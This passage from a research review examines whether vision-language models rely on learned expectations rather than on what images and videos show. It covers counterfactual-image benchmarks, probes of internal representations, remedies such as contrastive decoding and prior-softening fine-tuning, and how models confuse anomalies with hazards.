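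*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers an even wider range of oddities. Its benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 items with generated images that break common sense in one or more of five ways. An object may be in the wrong place (a boat in a bathroom), have the wrong colour or material (a black banana), be the wrong size (a cat taller than a building), defy physics (a glass of water in mid-air) or be in an impossible state (a burning ice cube). Each image comes with six multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colours and number, how they relate to each other, and what is odd about them.

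People scored 96.0%, while GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models, scored 60.0%. On similar images of normal scenes, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1%. The four open models had larger drops from normal to odd images, of 38 to 45 points. Objects in the wrong place were among the easiest oddities for GPT-4.1, at 62%, and objects in the wrong state or used wrongly were the hardest, at 45%.

These results are weaker evidence about priors than those from CounterCount. An image counts as correct only if all six answers about it are correct, so a model that scores 60% may have given a much higher share of correct answers. Lin and colleagues also did not report how many of the errors matched common sense. Some errors came instead from the models' tendency to choose the earlier options and neglect the last one, whatever the picture showed. GPT-4.1 may have scored higher because it wrote the captions and questions,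 which the researchers then corrected. All eight models are also old now, and the newest dates from spring 2025.

### Rare scenes that really occur

A VLM that fails on impossible images could still describe rare but real events reliably. People have no practical need for a VLM to report five-legged dogs. If a photograph seems to show one, the most likely explanations are a second dog standing behind the first or a doctored picture, and a careful observer might well say the dog has four legs.

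Part of this objection is easy to answer. The questions are about what is in the picture, and people who see the pictures answer correctly. Some of the altered images also show things that exist, such as three-legged cats and cottages with three chimneys. But the objection is correct that the tests do not distinguish the improbable from the impossible, and real hazards are only ever improbable.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark of 4,500 images that break common expectations, each with a four-option question about the unexpected detail. They had a language model list 1,200 expectations, such as that water flows downwards, and describe three real situations that break each one. They then searched the web for photographs of these situations and generated images where they could not find enough. One image shows a boy who has written 110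 as the answer to a sum, where the correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

The label "rare but real" is somewhat generous. The collection includes a boy cracking a walnut with his smartphone in a science-fiction setting, and an oil painting of a child staring at a square watermelon. Square watermelons exist, but the painting is far from anything a camera would record. The benchmark is therefore closer to real use than VLMBias or CounterCount, but it is not a sample of real use.

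Unlike earlier tests, it does not assume that all models have the same prior expectations. That assumption is safe for the number of legs on a dog, but not for everything. Ma and colleagues found that models agreed with each other on less than 80% of prior answers. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, expected dolphins to be pink, so asking it the color of a pink dolphin in a photograph would not show whether it had used the image.

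The researchers therefore ask every question twice. The first time, the model gets the question and the options without the image, and an instruction to guess if it cannot see a picture. This gives its own prior answer. The second time, it gets the image as well. If the prior answer happens to be correct, the question drops out for that model. The *prior adherence rate* is the share of the remaining questions on which the image did not change the model's answer:

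prior adherence rate = N(answer with image = prior answer, and prior answer is wrong) / N(prior answer is wrong)

N is the number of questions that meet the condition. Suppose a model guesses that a swan is white, but the photograph shows a black one. If the model answers "white" again, that answer counts towards the adherence rate. "Black" is correct, and "grey" is a different kind of error.

The three commercial models in the test gave the following results on the questions where their prior answer was wrong.

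| Model | Prior answer | Correct answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 3.7% |

When these models were wrong, they gave the answer their learned expectations favored almost nine times out of ten. This share is even higher than in CounterCount, although the models made fewer errors overall. Most of the scenes could occur in reality, so the pattern can't be dismissed as a response to impossible images. The 21 open models had adherence rates between 30% and 72%.

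All 24 models had the most trouble with scientific and mathematical expectations, such as the result of a sum, and nearly all had the least trouble with physical properties, such as the colour of a fruit. GPT-5.5's failure rates were 35% and 12%, respectively. This fits the idea that firmer knowledge is harder to override, since a sum has only one right answer but fruit comes in many colours.

An adherence rate of 26% means that models gave the expected answer 26% of the time when the image contradicted it. The share of all reports on rare scenes that are wrong may be different, because each question targets the one detail that breaks an expectation. Without the images, GPT-5.5 guessed only 39 of the 4,500 answers correctly, whereas random guessing would get about 1,125 right, so the expected answer is almost always wrong on these questions. A photograph of a black swan on a lake also contains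 water, reeds and a beak, and a model that expects these will describe them correctly. How often images contradict a model's expectations depends on where people use it.

The method can also misjudge a model's prior, because it captures only what the model expects from the words of the question. CounterCount suggests that much of the expectation arises when a model recognises something in the picture. If the question mentions only "the object on the table", the model's guess without the image may have little to do with what it expects once it sees a watermelon. The adherence rate would then miss some of the prior's influence.

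### Whether larger models do better

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that prior adherence improves with scale, although they conclude that it does not. The table shows the smallest and largest models they tested in each open family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Prior adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2 → 38 | 51.5% → 30.0% |
| InternVL3 | 2 → 78 | 62.8% → 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 → 72 | 63.2% → 37.0% |
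| Qwen3-VL | 2 → 8 | 59.4% → 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 → 27 | 55.6% → 39.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 → 72 | 72.1% → 59.5% |

The rate falls as models get larger in every family, and by more than a quarter in all but LLaVA-OneVision. It falls at every step up in size except the one from 38 to 78 billion parameters in InternVL3, where it rises by 0.15 points. That rise is doubtful, because the paper's separate figures for the six kinds of expectation all fall by about two points at the same step. Those figures fall at every step in every family, which contradicts the paper's statement that larger models follow their priors more strongly on several of the six.

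Larger models respond more strongly to images on average, but some of their expectations still barely move. Ma and colleagues measured how far the image shifts an open model's log odds in favour of the correct answer. The average shift rose from 3.2 in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 9.6 in the largest, which means that the image multiplied the odds by about 25 in the smallest and about 15,000 in the largest. Yet the share of questions on which the image had little effect did not shrink to match, and in some model families it grew.

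CounterCount's results are broadly consistent with this. In most of the open model families it tested, larger models were more accurate on altered images and gave the usual number less often. The exception was Gemma 3, whose larger versions did worse. Size was not the only factor, since both commercial models scored below the best open ones despite presumably being larger.

VLMBias found the opposite. Vo and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two of Mistral's Pixtral, and in both families the larger model gave the usual answer more often. For Qwen, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the share of usual answers from 53% to 68% in VLMBias but cut the prior adherence rate from 55% to 37% in ViSiP-Bench. Both benchmarks tested the same two Qwen models, so the difference must come from the tests.

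The VLMBias figures suggest an explanation. Accuracy was low for both Qwen models, at 16.6% for the smaller and 13.9% for the larger. The larger difference was in wrong answers other than the learned one, which fell from about 31% of answers to 18% with the larger model. Pixtral showed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising by about a point and these other errors falling from 29% to 14%. Neither size seems to have been able to read most of the alterations. When they couldn't, the smaller model often gave an arbitrary number, while the larger one more reliably gave the number it had learned. The larger model could use the evidence in ViSiP-Bench, where the oddities are more visible.

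If this is right, scale helps when a model can extract the unusual detail from the image, but makes its errors more predictable when it cannot. Predictable errors would be unwelcome in a perception report, because readers are less likely to check a report that a dog has four legs than one that contains a strange number.

How a model is trained can matter more than its size. Moondream, a model of only 2 billion parameters that counts by pointing to each object in turn, scored 33% on VLMBias, higher than GPT-5. Other remedies, such as adding warnings to the prompt or giving the model time to reason, have generally had smaller effects.

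The evidence on still images covers commercial models up to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in the summer of 2026. Alzahrani and colleagues tested these two models without reasoning. None of these benchmarks has scores for GPT-6 Astra or other frontier models released since. GPT-5 improved quickly on the chess pieces but little on the animals, so newer models may well have solved some of these domains and not others.

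## Whether the evidence is missed or overruled, and what restores it

A model that reports two legs on a three-legged peacock may never have registered the third leg, or it may have registered the leg and answered "two" anyway. The first error is an *encoding failure*, in which the model never encoded the visual evidence in a usable form. The second is a *prior override*, in which the evidence was present but the learned prior determined the answer. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) built a set of video tests around this distinction in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*.

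An encoding failure and a prior override both produce the report "two legs". In an encoding failure, nothing the encoder extracted separates three legs from two, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the posterior odds roughly equal the prior odds. "Two" is then the best answer available, even for a model that weights its prior correctly. In a prior override, the model's internal states do favour three legs, and the model would change its answer if it gave its prior less weight.

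A warning in the prompt or an adjustment to the language model can bring out evidence that the encoder kept, but supplying evidence it discarded takes a clearer image, a different encoder or new training. Many real errors probably fall between these two cases, because the encoder keeps only a faint trace of the evidence and even a mild prior can outweigh it.

### Looking for the evidence inside the model

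Researchers can search an open model for the evidence with a *linear probe*. They run many clips through the model without changing it, and record the vector h that it produces at one stage, such as the encoder's output or the ninth layer of the language model. They then train a very simple classifier to predict some property of the clip from that vector alone, for example whether the clip runs forwards or backwards:

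score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

The probe scores each possible answer c by multiplying every number in h by a learned weight, then adding up the results and a constant. It picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe does well on new clips, that stage contains the information in an easily usable form. If it does no better than guessing, the information is either absent or stored in a way that a weighted sum cannot extract.

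Sethuraman and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, at six stages. One set of probes classified clips as forward or reversed. Another classified camera motion as zooming in, zooming out, panning left or panning right, in synthetic clips where nothing else moved.

| Stage | Direction of time (guessing: 50%) | Camera motion (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
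| Projector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

The encoder captures the direction of time reasonably well, but the language model loses it somewhere between layers 9 and 18. This fits how such models describe a reversed video of a burning candle: the candle grows back, but they report it melting as usual. Camera motion is hard to decode at every stage, so later layers have little information to lose. Sethuraman and colleagues therefore classify the errors about time as prior overrides and the errors about camera motion as encoding failures.

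The contrast is somewhat less clear than it looks. The probes on the encoder and projector used different inputs from those on the language model, so the fair comparison for time is the fall from about 67% to 52% within the language model. The language model probes also read only the last visual token, and the information could have moved to another position in the sequence. For camera motion, the encoder's features were averaged over each frame before probing. Zooming and panning differ mainly in how movement varies across the frame, so averaging may have removed part of the signal. Even so, 39.3% on 320 test clips is well above chance, so camera motion is better described as weakly encoded than as never encoded.

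In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found mixed results for still images. They used images from VLMBias, the collection of five-legged dogs and similar oddities, and trained a probe at every layer to read off the correct number. Each probe was a small neural network, which can extract more than a linear probe. Among errors in which the model gave the usual number, a reliable probe at some middle layer had given the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These errors look like prior overrides. The others could be encoding failures, or cases where the evidence was present but weaker. The shares may be a little high, because testing probes at some 30 layers gives many chances for one to favour the true number.

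A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Zhou and colleagues took 197 pairs of normal and altered images and ran the smaller model on the normal one. At one layer at a time, they replaced its state at the end of the prompt with the state from the altered image. Swaps in the early and middle layers barely affected the answer. Around layers 21 to 23 of 36, they began to push it towards the altered number, and at layer 27 the effect more than tripled. But even a swap at the last layer, which carries over the full effect of the altered image, raised the log odds of the true number against the usual one by only 0.30 on average. Adding a leg therefore multiplied the odds by only about 1.35, even though it changed the correct answer.

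Fang and colleagues found signs that models overrule visual evidence they have picked up, without looking inside the models. They had five models fill in a blank in a caption, and first asked questions that tested whether each model had picked up the relevant visual evidence. Even when the models answered all of these questions correctly, all five filled in the blank less accurately if the wording strongly favoured one word. Rewording the caption to weaken that expectation could change a model's choice, although the relevant visual evidence stayed the same.

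### Inserted objects and missing seconds

The behavioural part of REVEAL covers 12 video models, the newest from 2025. In one test, Sethuraman and colleagues edited videos of everyday activities at home. Some edits changed what was visible in the frames by inserting an object, shifting the colours or adding noise. Others disturbed the order of events by shuffling frames, mixing in another scene or cutting out several seconds. The models generated a description of each video and a judgement of whether anything was wrong with it.

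Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of the spatial anomalies but only 30.6% of the temporal ones. People detected 93% of the spatial anomalies and 97% of the temporal ones. All the other models detected fewer temporal anomalies than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.5% on spatial anomalies and 15.7% on temporal ones, and GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 78.8% and 9.3%. Larger models did better only on spatial anomalies. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the spatial score rose from 19.3% to 56.2%, while the temporal score stayed just under 3%.

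The fading signal in the probe results is only indirect evidence of why Gemini scored 30.6%. The probes tested reversed clips, while the score covers shuffles, mixed scenes and cuts. Nobody outside Google can probe Gemini, so its errors could have a different cause.

A related test removed an important action from a video and presented the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right sequence of events from four options 70% of the time, compared with 82% for people. When it summarised the video in its own words, only 38% of its summaries avoided inventing content, compared with 78% for people. This is a bad sign for perception reports, which are usually free descriptions.

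Familiar procedures had a similar effect. Sethuraman and colleagues rearranged cooking videos so that, for example, serving came before cooking, and asked about the order of the steps. They asked the same questions about blank and unrelated videos. Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were answers that gave the standard order, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose an option for answers not shown in the video, but did so only 9.3% of the time on ten-second blank videos.

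Users can also supply a false expectation directly. When a self-described video expert made a false claim about a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected it 78.9% of the time and people 89.6%, but the other ten models tested did so less than half the time. The test included no true claims, so it cannot separate deference to the user from a general tendency to agree. Under a sufficiently assertive prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output probabilities were almost the same for a real video and for random noise.

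### When the typical answer is all that is left

On a six-way test of camera motion, the eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Guessing would give 16.7%, and people scored 98%. Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger zooms did not help. In a test closer to real use, the models had to judge from clips filmed from a moving car whether the car changed lanes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the lane change in 24 of 118 clips that contained one, a miss rate of 80%. The other five models with published counts missed between 83% and 92%. People made no mistakes on a sample of 50 clips. The models typically reported that the car had stayed in its lane, as cars usually do. This looks like a clear case of a learned prior overruling what the camera recorded.

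The published scores suggest another explanation, that the models' answers barely depended on whether the car changed lanes. The scores imply that about 82 further clips had no lane change, and that Gemini wrongly reported a lane change in about 11 of them. So it reported a lane change in 20% of the clips that had one and 13% of the clips that did not. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 15% and 17%.

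An extreme override could produce the same numbers, because a model that always follows its prior also ignores the evidence. But the probes found little trace of camera motion in the one model examined, even at the encoder. If a model receives almost no information about how the camera moved, "stayed in its lane" is the most probable answer, so defaulting to it does not prove that a prior overrode the evidence. An encoding failure is the likelier explanation here, but it is not established. Sethuraman and colleagues did not probe the lane-change clips, and a lane change leaves other clues, such as road markings passing beneath the car.

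Researchers traced one encoding failure to the design of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its encoder processes a video in separate blocks, each covering a small region of one or two neighbouring frames, and never compares patches across blocks. The language model can relate the blocks afterwards, but only through summaries the encoder made of each block in isolation. When a line continued from one group of frames to the next, the model could not identify where it led, however thick the researchers drew it.

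Changing the input can reduce this kind of failure. The researchers cut pictures into quarters and asked questions that no single quarter could answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% correctly when it saw the quarters one after another as a video, and 76% when all four appeared together in one frame. People scored 84% and 96%, respectively. Both formats contained the same evidence, but with the single frame the model did not have to combine it across time.

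### Testing a model with worked examples

Wang and colleagues used a test that, unlike probes, doesn't require access to a model's internal states. Before asking about the three-legged peacock, they gave the model worked examples, such as a five-legged dog with the answer 5 and an ordinary parrot with the answer 2. These examples don't change the model's parameters, and a handful of them is unlikely to teach it to see legs. If the examples correct the model's answer about the peacock, it could probably already count the legs.

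The benchmark has 650 typical images and 510 that conflict with learned expectations. It covers animals' leg counts and colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions objects face and their positions relative to one another. The researchers made both groups with the same image generator so that a picture's style would not reveal whether it was altered.

With 16 examples, the largest model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, gained 27.2 percentage points on the prior-conflicting images and 2.9 on the typical ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on prior-conflicting images and lost 1.6 on typical ones. If the examples had mainly taught the format of the answer, scores should have risen on both kinds of image. Typical images leave less room for improvement, but the 32-billion model started at 86.9% on them and still did not improve.

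Further experiments support the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues identified the image tokens whose internal representations corresponded to words such as "peacock" and blocked them while the model answered. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at counting legs, on typical and altered animals together, from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it to 28.2%. Recognising the animal therefore seems to cause some of the errors. On typical images alone, blocking the identified tokens lowered the model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points.

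The researchers mixed typical and altered images in roughly equal numbers in the worked examples where they could, so a model could infer that strange leg counts were common in this setting. Part of the gain might therefore come from a weaker prior for the usual count rather than a closer look at the picture. This would still support the diagnosis that the evidence is overruled rather than missed, because weakening the prior helps only if the evidence is available. Examples that involved counting plain shapes, with no odd animals, raised accuracy on the same leg-counting questions from 32.1% to 43.5%, while animal examples raised it to 54.4%. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on showing the model any strange animals, which gives an idea of how much their frequency in the examples matters.

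Earlier, Vo and colleagues had found that examples helped little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few examples with too little variety in their answers. Their own results also have clear limits:

- Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the 8-billion model became 11.5 points worse at judging unusual orientations.
- Gains shrank for animals with four or five legs. For plain shapes numbering 8 to 16, the examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.
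- On ordinary animals, the two largest models became 6 to 7 points worse at counting legs.
- Examples from other tasks hardly transferred. Questions about animal colours improved leg counting by 2.5 points, while questions about the shapes of traffic signs reduced it by 6.9.

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can bring out an ability that a prior suppresses, but cannot reliably create one. The test is therefore more informative when it succeeds, because a model that fails it may either lack the ability or make poor use of examples. The smallest Qwen3-VL model seems to make poor use of them, since scrambling the answers in 32 examples left its accuracy on simple images almost unchanged. The same scrambling cut the largest model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%.

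### What shifting attention recovers

*Attention* is the set of weights that determines how much a language model draws on each patch and word when it computes the next token. Alzahrani and colleagues measured the attention given to the parts a model had to count in altered CounterCount images, such as the rabbit's four ears. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches showing those parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in Gemma 3 4B they received 19.6% more.

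More attention may not cause the correct answers, since parts that stand out could both attract attention and be easier to count. The researchers therefore artificially increased the attention to those patches, and in some settings also hid the rest of the image from selected parts of the model. Accuracy on altered images rose by 3.3 points on average across 14 open models, and the share of answers that gave the usual number fell by 4.0 points. They tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

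Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models encode the evidence but underuse it. The experiment supports this for some errors. But models gave the usual number for about 39% of altered images, and the intervention removed only about one in ten of these answers. In the rest, the models may have overridden the evidence in a way that changing attention weights cannot undo, or they may have failed to encode it.

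Two other interventions had slightly larger effects. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models. A warning that some images were digitally altered, with an instruction to count only what is visible, also raised accuracy by 4.3 points and had little effect on typical images. With the warning, the models still averaged 53.8% on altered images, compared with 97.8% for people.

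### Subtracting the prior

*Contrastive decoding* tries to remove the prior's influence from the output itself. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image x and once with a distorted copy x′. It then favours answers that the real image made more probable. In its usual form, the adjusted score for an answer a to question q is

score(a) = (1 + α) × log p(a | x, q) − α × log p(a | x′, q)

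where α sets the strength of the correction. If the copy is so distorted that it contains no evidence, the second term is α times the log of the learned prior. Contrastive decoding is then much like subtracting a log prior.

The weighted version of Bayes' rule shows what this achieves. Suppose that a model gives its prior a weight of k. Its log odds are k × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio with the real image, and only k × log prior odds with the distorted one. Combining the two as above gives

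adjusted log odds = k × log prior odds + (1 + α) × log likelihood ratio

The correction multiplies the weight on the evidence by 1 + α and leaves the weight on the prior unchanged, so the prior's weight relative to the evidence falls from k to k / (1 + α). For a model with k = 1.5, setting α = 0.5 restores the correct balance. With α = 1, the relative weight would be 0.75, and the model would start to report unusual things on weak evidence. In an encoding failure, the log likelihood ratio is zero, so the correction has no effect at any value of α.

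The formula also shows why the choice of distortion matters. In CounterCount, much of the expectation came from recognising the subject. A blank image would give the model's expectation for "this animal", which might be four legs, but the expectation to subtract is the two legs of a peacock. The ideal copy would hide the legs and leave the peacock recognisable.

Ma and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with seven other methods on ViSiP-Bench, their collection of mostly rare but possible scenes, using Qwen3-VL-8B. Contrastive decoding lowered the prior adherence rate, the share of questions on which the model kept its wrong prior answer, from 42.7% to 39.2%. A method that increased attention to the image and subtracted the model's text-only output did about equally well, at 39.0%.

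### Retraining the expectation

Changing the model itself had larger effects. One method that Ma and colleagues tested penalises answers that the model would also give if shown an empty image. This gave the lowest adherence rate, 32.1%, but made the model much worse at other tasks. Its score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real photographs, fell from 71.5% to 53.1%. Its answers without an image also moved closer to random, which suggests that the penalty had damaged the model's knowledge.

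Ma and colleagues propose a gentler method called *MAPS*, for model-aware prior softening. They ask the model questions without images, each with ten possible answers, and select the expectations where it gives one answer a probability above 90%. For each of these, another language model writes 20 one-sentence descriptions of rare but real exceptions, such as black swans in Australia if the expectation is that swans are white. The researchers then train the original model on these sentences. Because the training uses only text, it makes the prior less extreme but cannot improve the encoder.

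MAPS reduced the adherence rate from 42.7% to 35.1%, while scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.6 points. In six other models, it cut the rate by 3.4 to 8.1 points and changed no general score by more than 0.9 points. A version that softened every expectation held with more than 50% confidence reduced adherence slightly further, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by five points on a test of expert-level questions. Learned expectations are often useful, so removing too many of them makes the model worse.

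The table compares the sizes of these effects in percentage points. The benchmarks use different models and vary in difficulty, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Remedy | Tested on | Accuracy on prior-conflicting images | Typical images or general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to focus on the image | ViSiP-Bench | +1.7 | not reported |
| Warning about altered images | CounterCount | +4.3 | little change |
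| Blurring the context | CounterCount | +4.3 | not reported |
| More attention to the whole image | ViSiP-Bench | +0.8 | not reported |
| More attention to the marked parts | CounterCount | +3.3 | not reported |
| Contrastive decoding | ViSiP-Bench | +4.2 | not reported |
| 16 worked examples, largest model | Wang and colleagues | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| Penalty on prior-driven answers | ViSiP-Bench | +10.7 | −18.4 to −6.6 |
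| MAPS | ViSiP-Bench | +7.7 | −1.6 to +0.9 |

Worked examples stand out, but the table omits their drawbacks. Thirty-two images with questions and answers fill much of a model's context window and slow it down, which matters for a system that has to describe a road in real time. The table also omits any new errors the methods cause. Contrastive decoding amplifies whatever the model extracts from the image, including its misreadings, so it probably adds some errors on ordinary scenes. Because ordinary scenes are so common, even a small loss of accuracy on them could add more errors than the method removes.

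### Whether reasoning helps

Results conflict on whether asking a model to think before it answers helps. When Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its adherence rate rose from 42.7% to 47.7% and its accuracy fell by 8.2 points. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched on the built-in thinking modes of four Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues found no consistent effect.

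The experiments tested different kinds of reasoning. Ma and colleagues told the model to reason at length, but used a version that its developers had not trained to do so. The models in CounterCount had that training and could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering. Wang and colleagues also used trained reasoning modes, but capped them at 1,024 tokens.

Written reasoning can also strengthen either side, because every word a model writes becomes part of its input. Writing "this is a dog, and dogs have four legs" adds text in favour of four, while listing each leg and where it is adds evidence from the picture. The question may affect which kind of reasoning a model writes. For the boy in ViSiP-Bench who wrote 110 where the sum comes to 114, working out the sum leads to the prior answer, 114, whereas careful work on a rabbit with four ears means counting the ears.

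In Ma and colleagues' test, errors that matched neither the prior answer nor the image also rose, from about 6% to 9% of the questions, so the prompt seems to have made the model less accurate in general, not just more reliant on the prior. Nobody has yet compared prompted and trained reasoning on the same model and benchmark, so it is unclear which explanation matters more. For now, there is no good reason to count on reasoning as a safeguard, but Ma and colleagues' result from one small model is not enough to show that reasoning generally does harm.

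### What someone must know in advance

For hazards, a remedy is most useful if it also works on anomalies nobody foresaw, but most of the larger gains came from methods that used some knowledge of what would be odd.

Blurring and targeted attention needed the most human input, because a person had already marked the unusual part by hand. These methods help explain why models fail, but anyone who could mark the anomaly would not need the model to report it. Without the marks, increasing attention to the whole image achieved very little. Fine-tuning on altered images can greatly improve accuracy, but it requires examples of the alterations. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of images from VLMBias, its accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%.

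Worked examples require less foresight from the person writing the prompt. Even examples of counting plain shapes helped, so the writer does not have to foresee a three-legged peacock, but must still know that the question will be about a number. CounterCount's warning to models that the counts might be unrealistic required the same knowledge.

MAPS needs a list of expectations that reality might violate. Ma and colleagues kept their training sentences separate from the benchmark scenes, but the method appears to start from the same 1,200 expectations they used to build the benchmark. Their results therefore do not show how well it works for an expectation that nobody listed. A developer could compile a list for roads, with entries such as "manholes have covers" and "traffic lights hang above the road", but would still leave things out.

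Contrastive decoding and a general instruction to focus on the image don't require anyone to know which property matters, so they are the easiest to apply to an open request such as "describe the road ahead". In Ma and colleagues' test, they raised accuracy by 4.2 and 1.7 points respectively, but the model still gave the answer it had learned to expect on about two in five questions where that answer was wrong.

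## Why rare and hazardous are not the same thing

Most of the altered images in these experiments, such as a rabbit with four ears, show nothing dangerous. The argument's third premise, that many hazards are rare or atypical, connects errors about such images to safety. That premise needs testing, because many unusual things are harmless and some serious dangers look ordinary. Models also make the opposite error and classify safe scenes as dangerous, which is the strongest evidence against the argument.

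### Four combinations

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and an anomaly is something unusual for its setting. A scene can contain one without the other, as these road examples show.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | An empty road in daylight | A pedestrian hidden behind a bus |
| **Rare** | An oddly painted car | Fire on the carriageway |

The argument is about rare hazards such as the fire. It does not require most hazards to be rare, or most rare things to be dangerous. It requires only that rare hazards account for much of the expected harm from wrong reports. For any group of hazards, that harm is

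expected harm = number of hazards × miss rate × average harm per miss

Suppose a million scenes contain 900 common hazards and 100 rare ones, all equally harmful if missed. A model that misses 10% of both kinds misses 90 common hazards and 10 rare ones, so the rare ones cause a tenth of the harm. If the model instead misses 60% of the rare hazards, they cause 40% of the harm. If missing a rare hazard is also three times as harmful as missing a common one, the rare hazards' share rises to two thirds.

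Familiar hazards can do a lot of harm. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, cites official figures showing that 1,034 workers died in the US construction industry in 2024. Transport and contact incidents, which include blows from vehicles, machinery and falling objects, accounted for 39% of the deaths. Moving machinery is common on building sites. But these totals do not measure how unusual each accident was, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from atypical events.

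To measure that share, researchers would need all the footage from a fleet of cars or a set of site cameras over a long period, including near misses and uneventful hours. People who did not know the outcome would rate how unusual each hazard was for its setting and how much harm it could have done. Researchers would then calculate the miss rates from the model's reports on the same footage. They would also have to decide in advance how broadly to define a kind of event, because a burning van, a loose horse and a fallen ladder are each rare on a road, but unusual obstacles as a whole may not be. Most benchmarks cannot show how often events occur, because their makers choose which scenes to include.

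### What a safe-or-unsafe question conceals

A model that calls every unusual scene dangerous and every ordinary scene safe would be right about the empty road and the fire, but it would raise a false alarm about the painted car and miss the pedestrian. It would get a perfect score on a test made only of empty roads and fires. Indukuri and colleagues built a benchmark that can expose this confusion because it requires the model to judge danger and oddness separately.

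The researchers generated 610 images from descriptions of scenes in public image collections, covering subjects such as construction sites, natural disasters and weapons. 213 images were safe and ordinary, 113 were only anomalous, 111 were only hazardous and 173 were both anomalous and hazardous. They labelled the images independently, discussed disagreements and dropped any image they could not agree on.

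They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and three Mistral models, using equal numbers of images from the four groups. Every prompt defined a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm in normal interaction, and an anomaly as a clear violation of what is normal for the setting. One version of the prompt added only brief instructions, another gave four worked examples, and another took the model step by step through the hazard and then the anomaly. The table shows results for two of the models, calculated from the published precision and recall.

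| Model | Prompt | Hazardous scenes missed | Other scenes called hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Instructions | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Worked examples | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 3% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Instructions | 11% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Worked examples | 12% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Step by step | 4% | 36% |

False alarms outnumbered misses for every model and prompt. Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake anomalies for hazards. Their scores fit this conclusion but do not establish it, because the scores combine false alarms about odd scenes with false alarms about ordinary ones.

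*Beyond Behaviour* (2026), a study of three models that control robots, offers some support. It measured how unusual the models' internal states became as a hazard in a video turned into an accident. The states differed clearly from those during calm footage. But after the researchers controlled for movement and changes in appearance, the difference in the models' vision and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. Much of the reaction was therefore to visual change, which occurs in many harmless events as well as harmful ones.

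Gemini 3 Flash with worked examples had the best overall result in the benchmark. It got the hazard label wrong for about 16% of images and the anomaly label wrong for about 31%, so it got both right for at most about 69%. Asking only whether each scene was safe or unsafe would not have revealed the higher error rate on anomalies. The concept of an anomaly may be part of the difficulty, since the annotators also disagreed more about anomalies than about hazards.

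Indukuri and colleagues also replaced each image with a one-paragraph description. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions without being told their purpose, and the researchers checked that they were accurate and detailed enough to justify a classification. Given brief instructions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash each recognised 70% of the anomalies from the images but only 52% from the descriptions. Recognition of hazards fell less, from 95% to 91% for GPT-4.1 and from 89% to 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anomalies can therefore be harder to notice from an accurate description than from the image.

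These results are preliminary. Each group had only about 100 images, all of them artificial, and the few annotators were not safety experts.

### Safe scenes that models call dangerous

Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, found false alarms on a much larger scale. They generated 100 pairs of images, each with an emergency and a closely matching safe scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a first-aid class practising on a dummy. They asked 17 models whether each situation appeared dangerous or safe. The models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also called 31–96% of the safe scenes dangerous.

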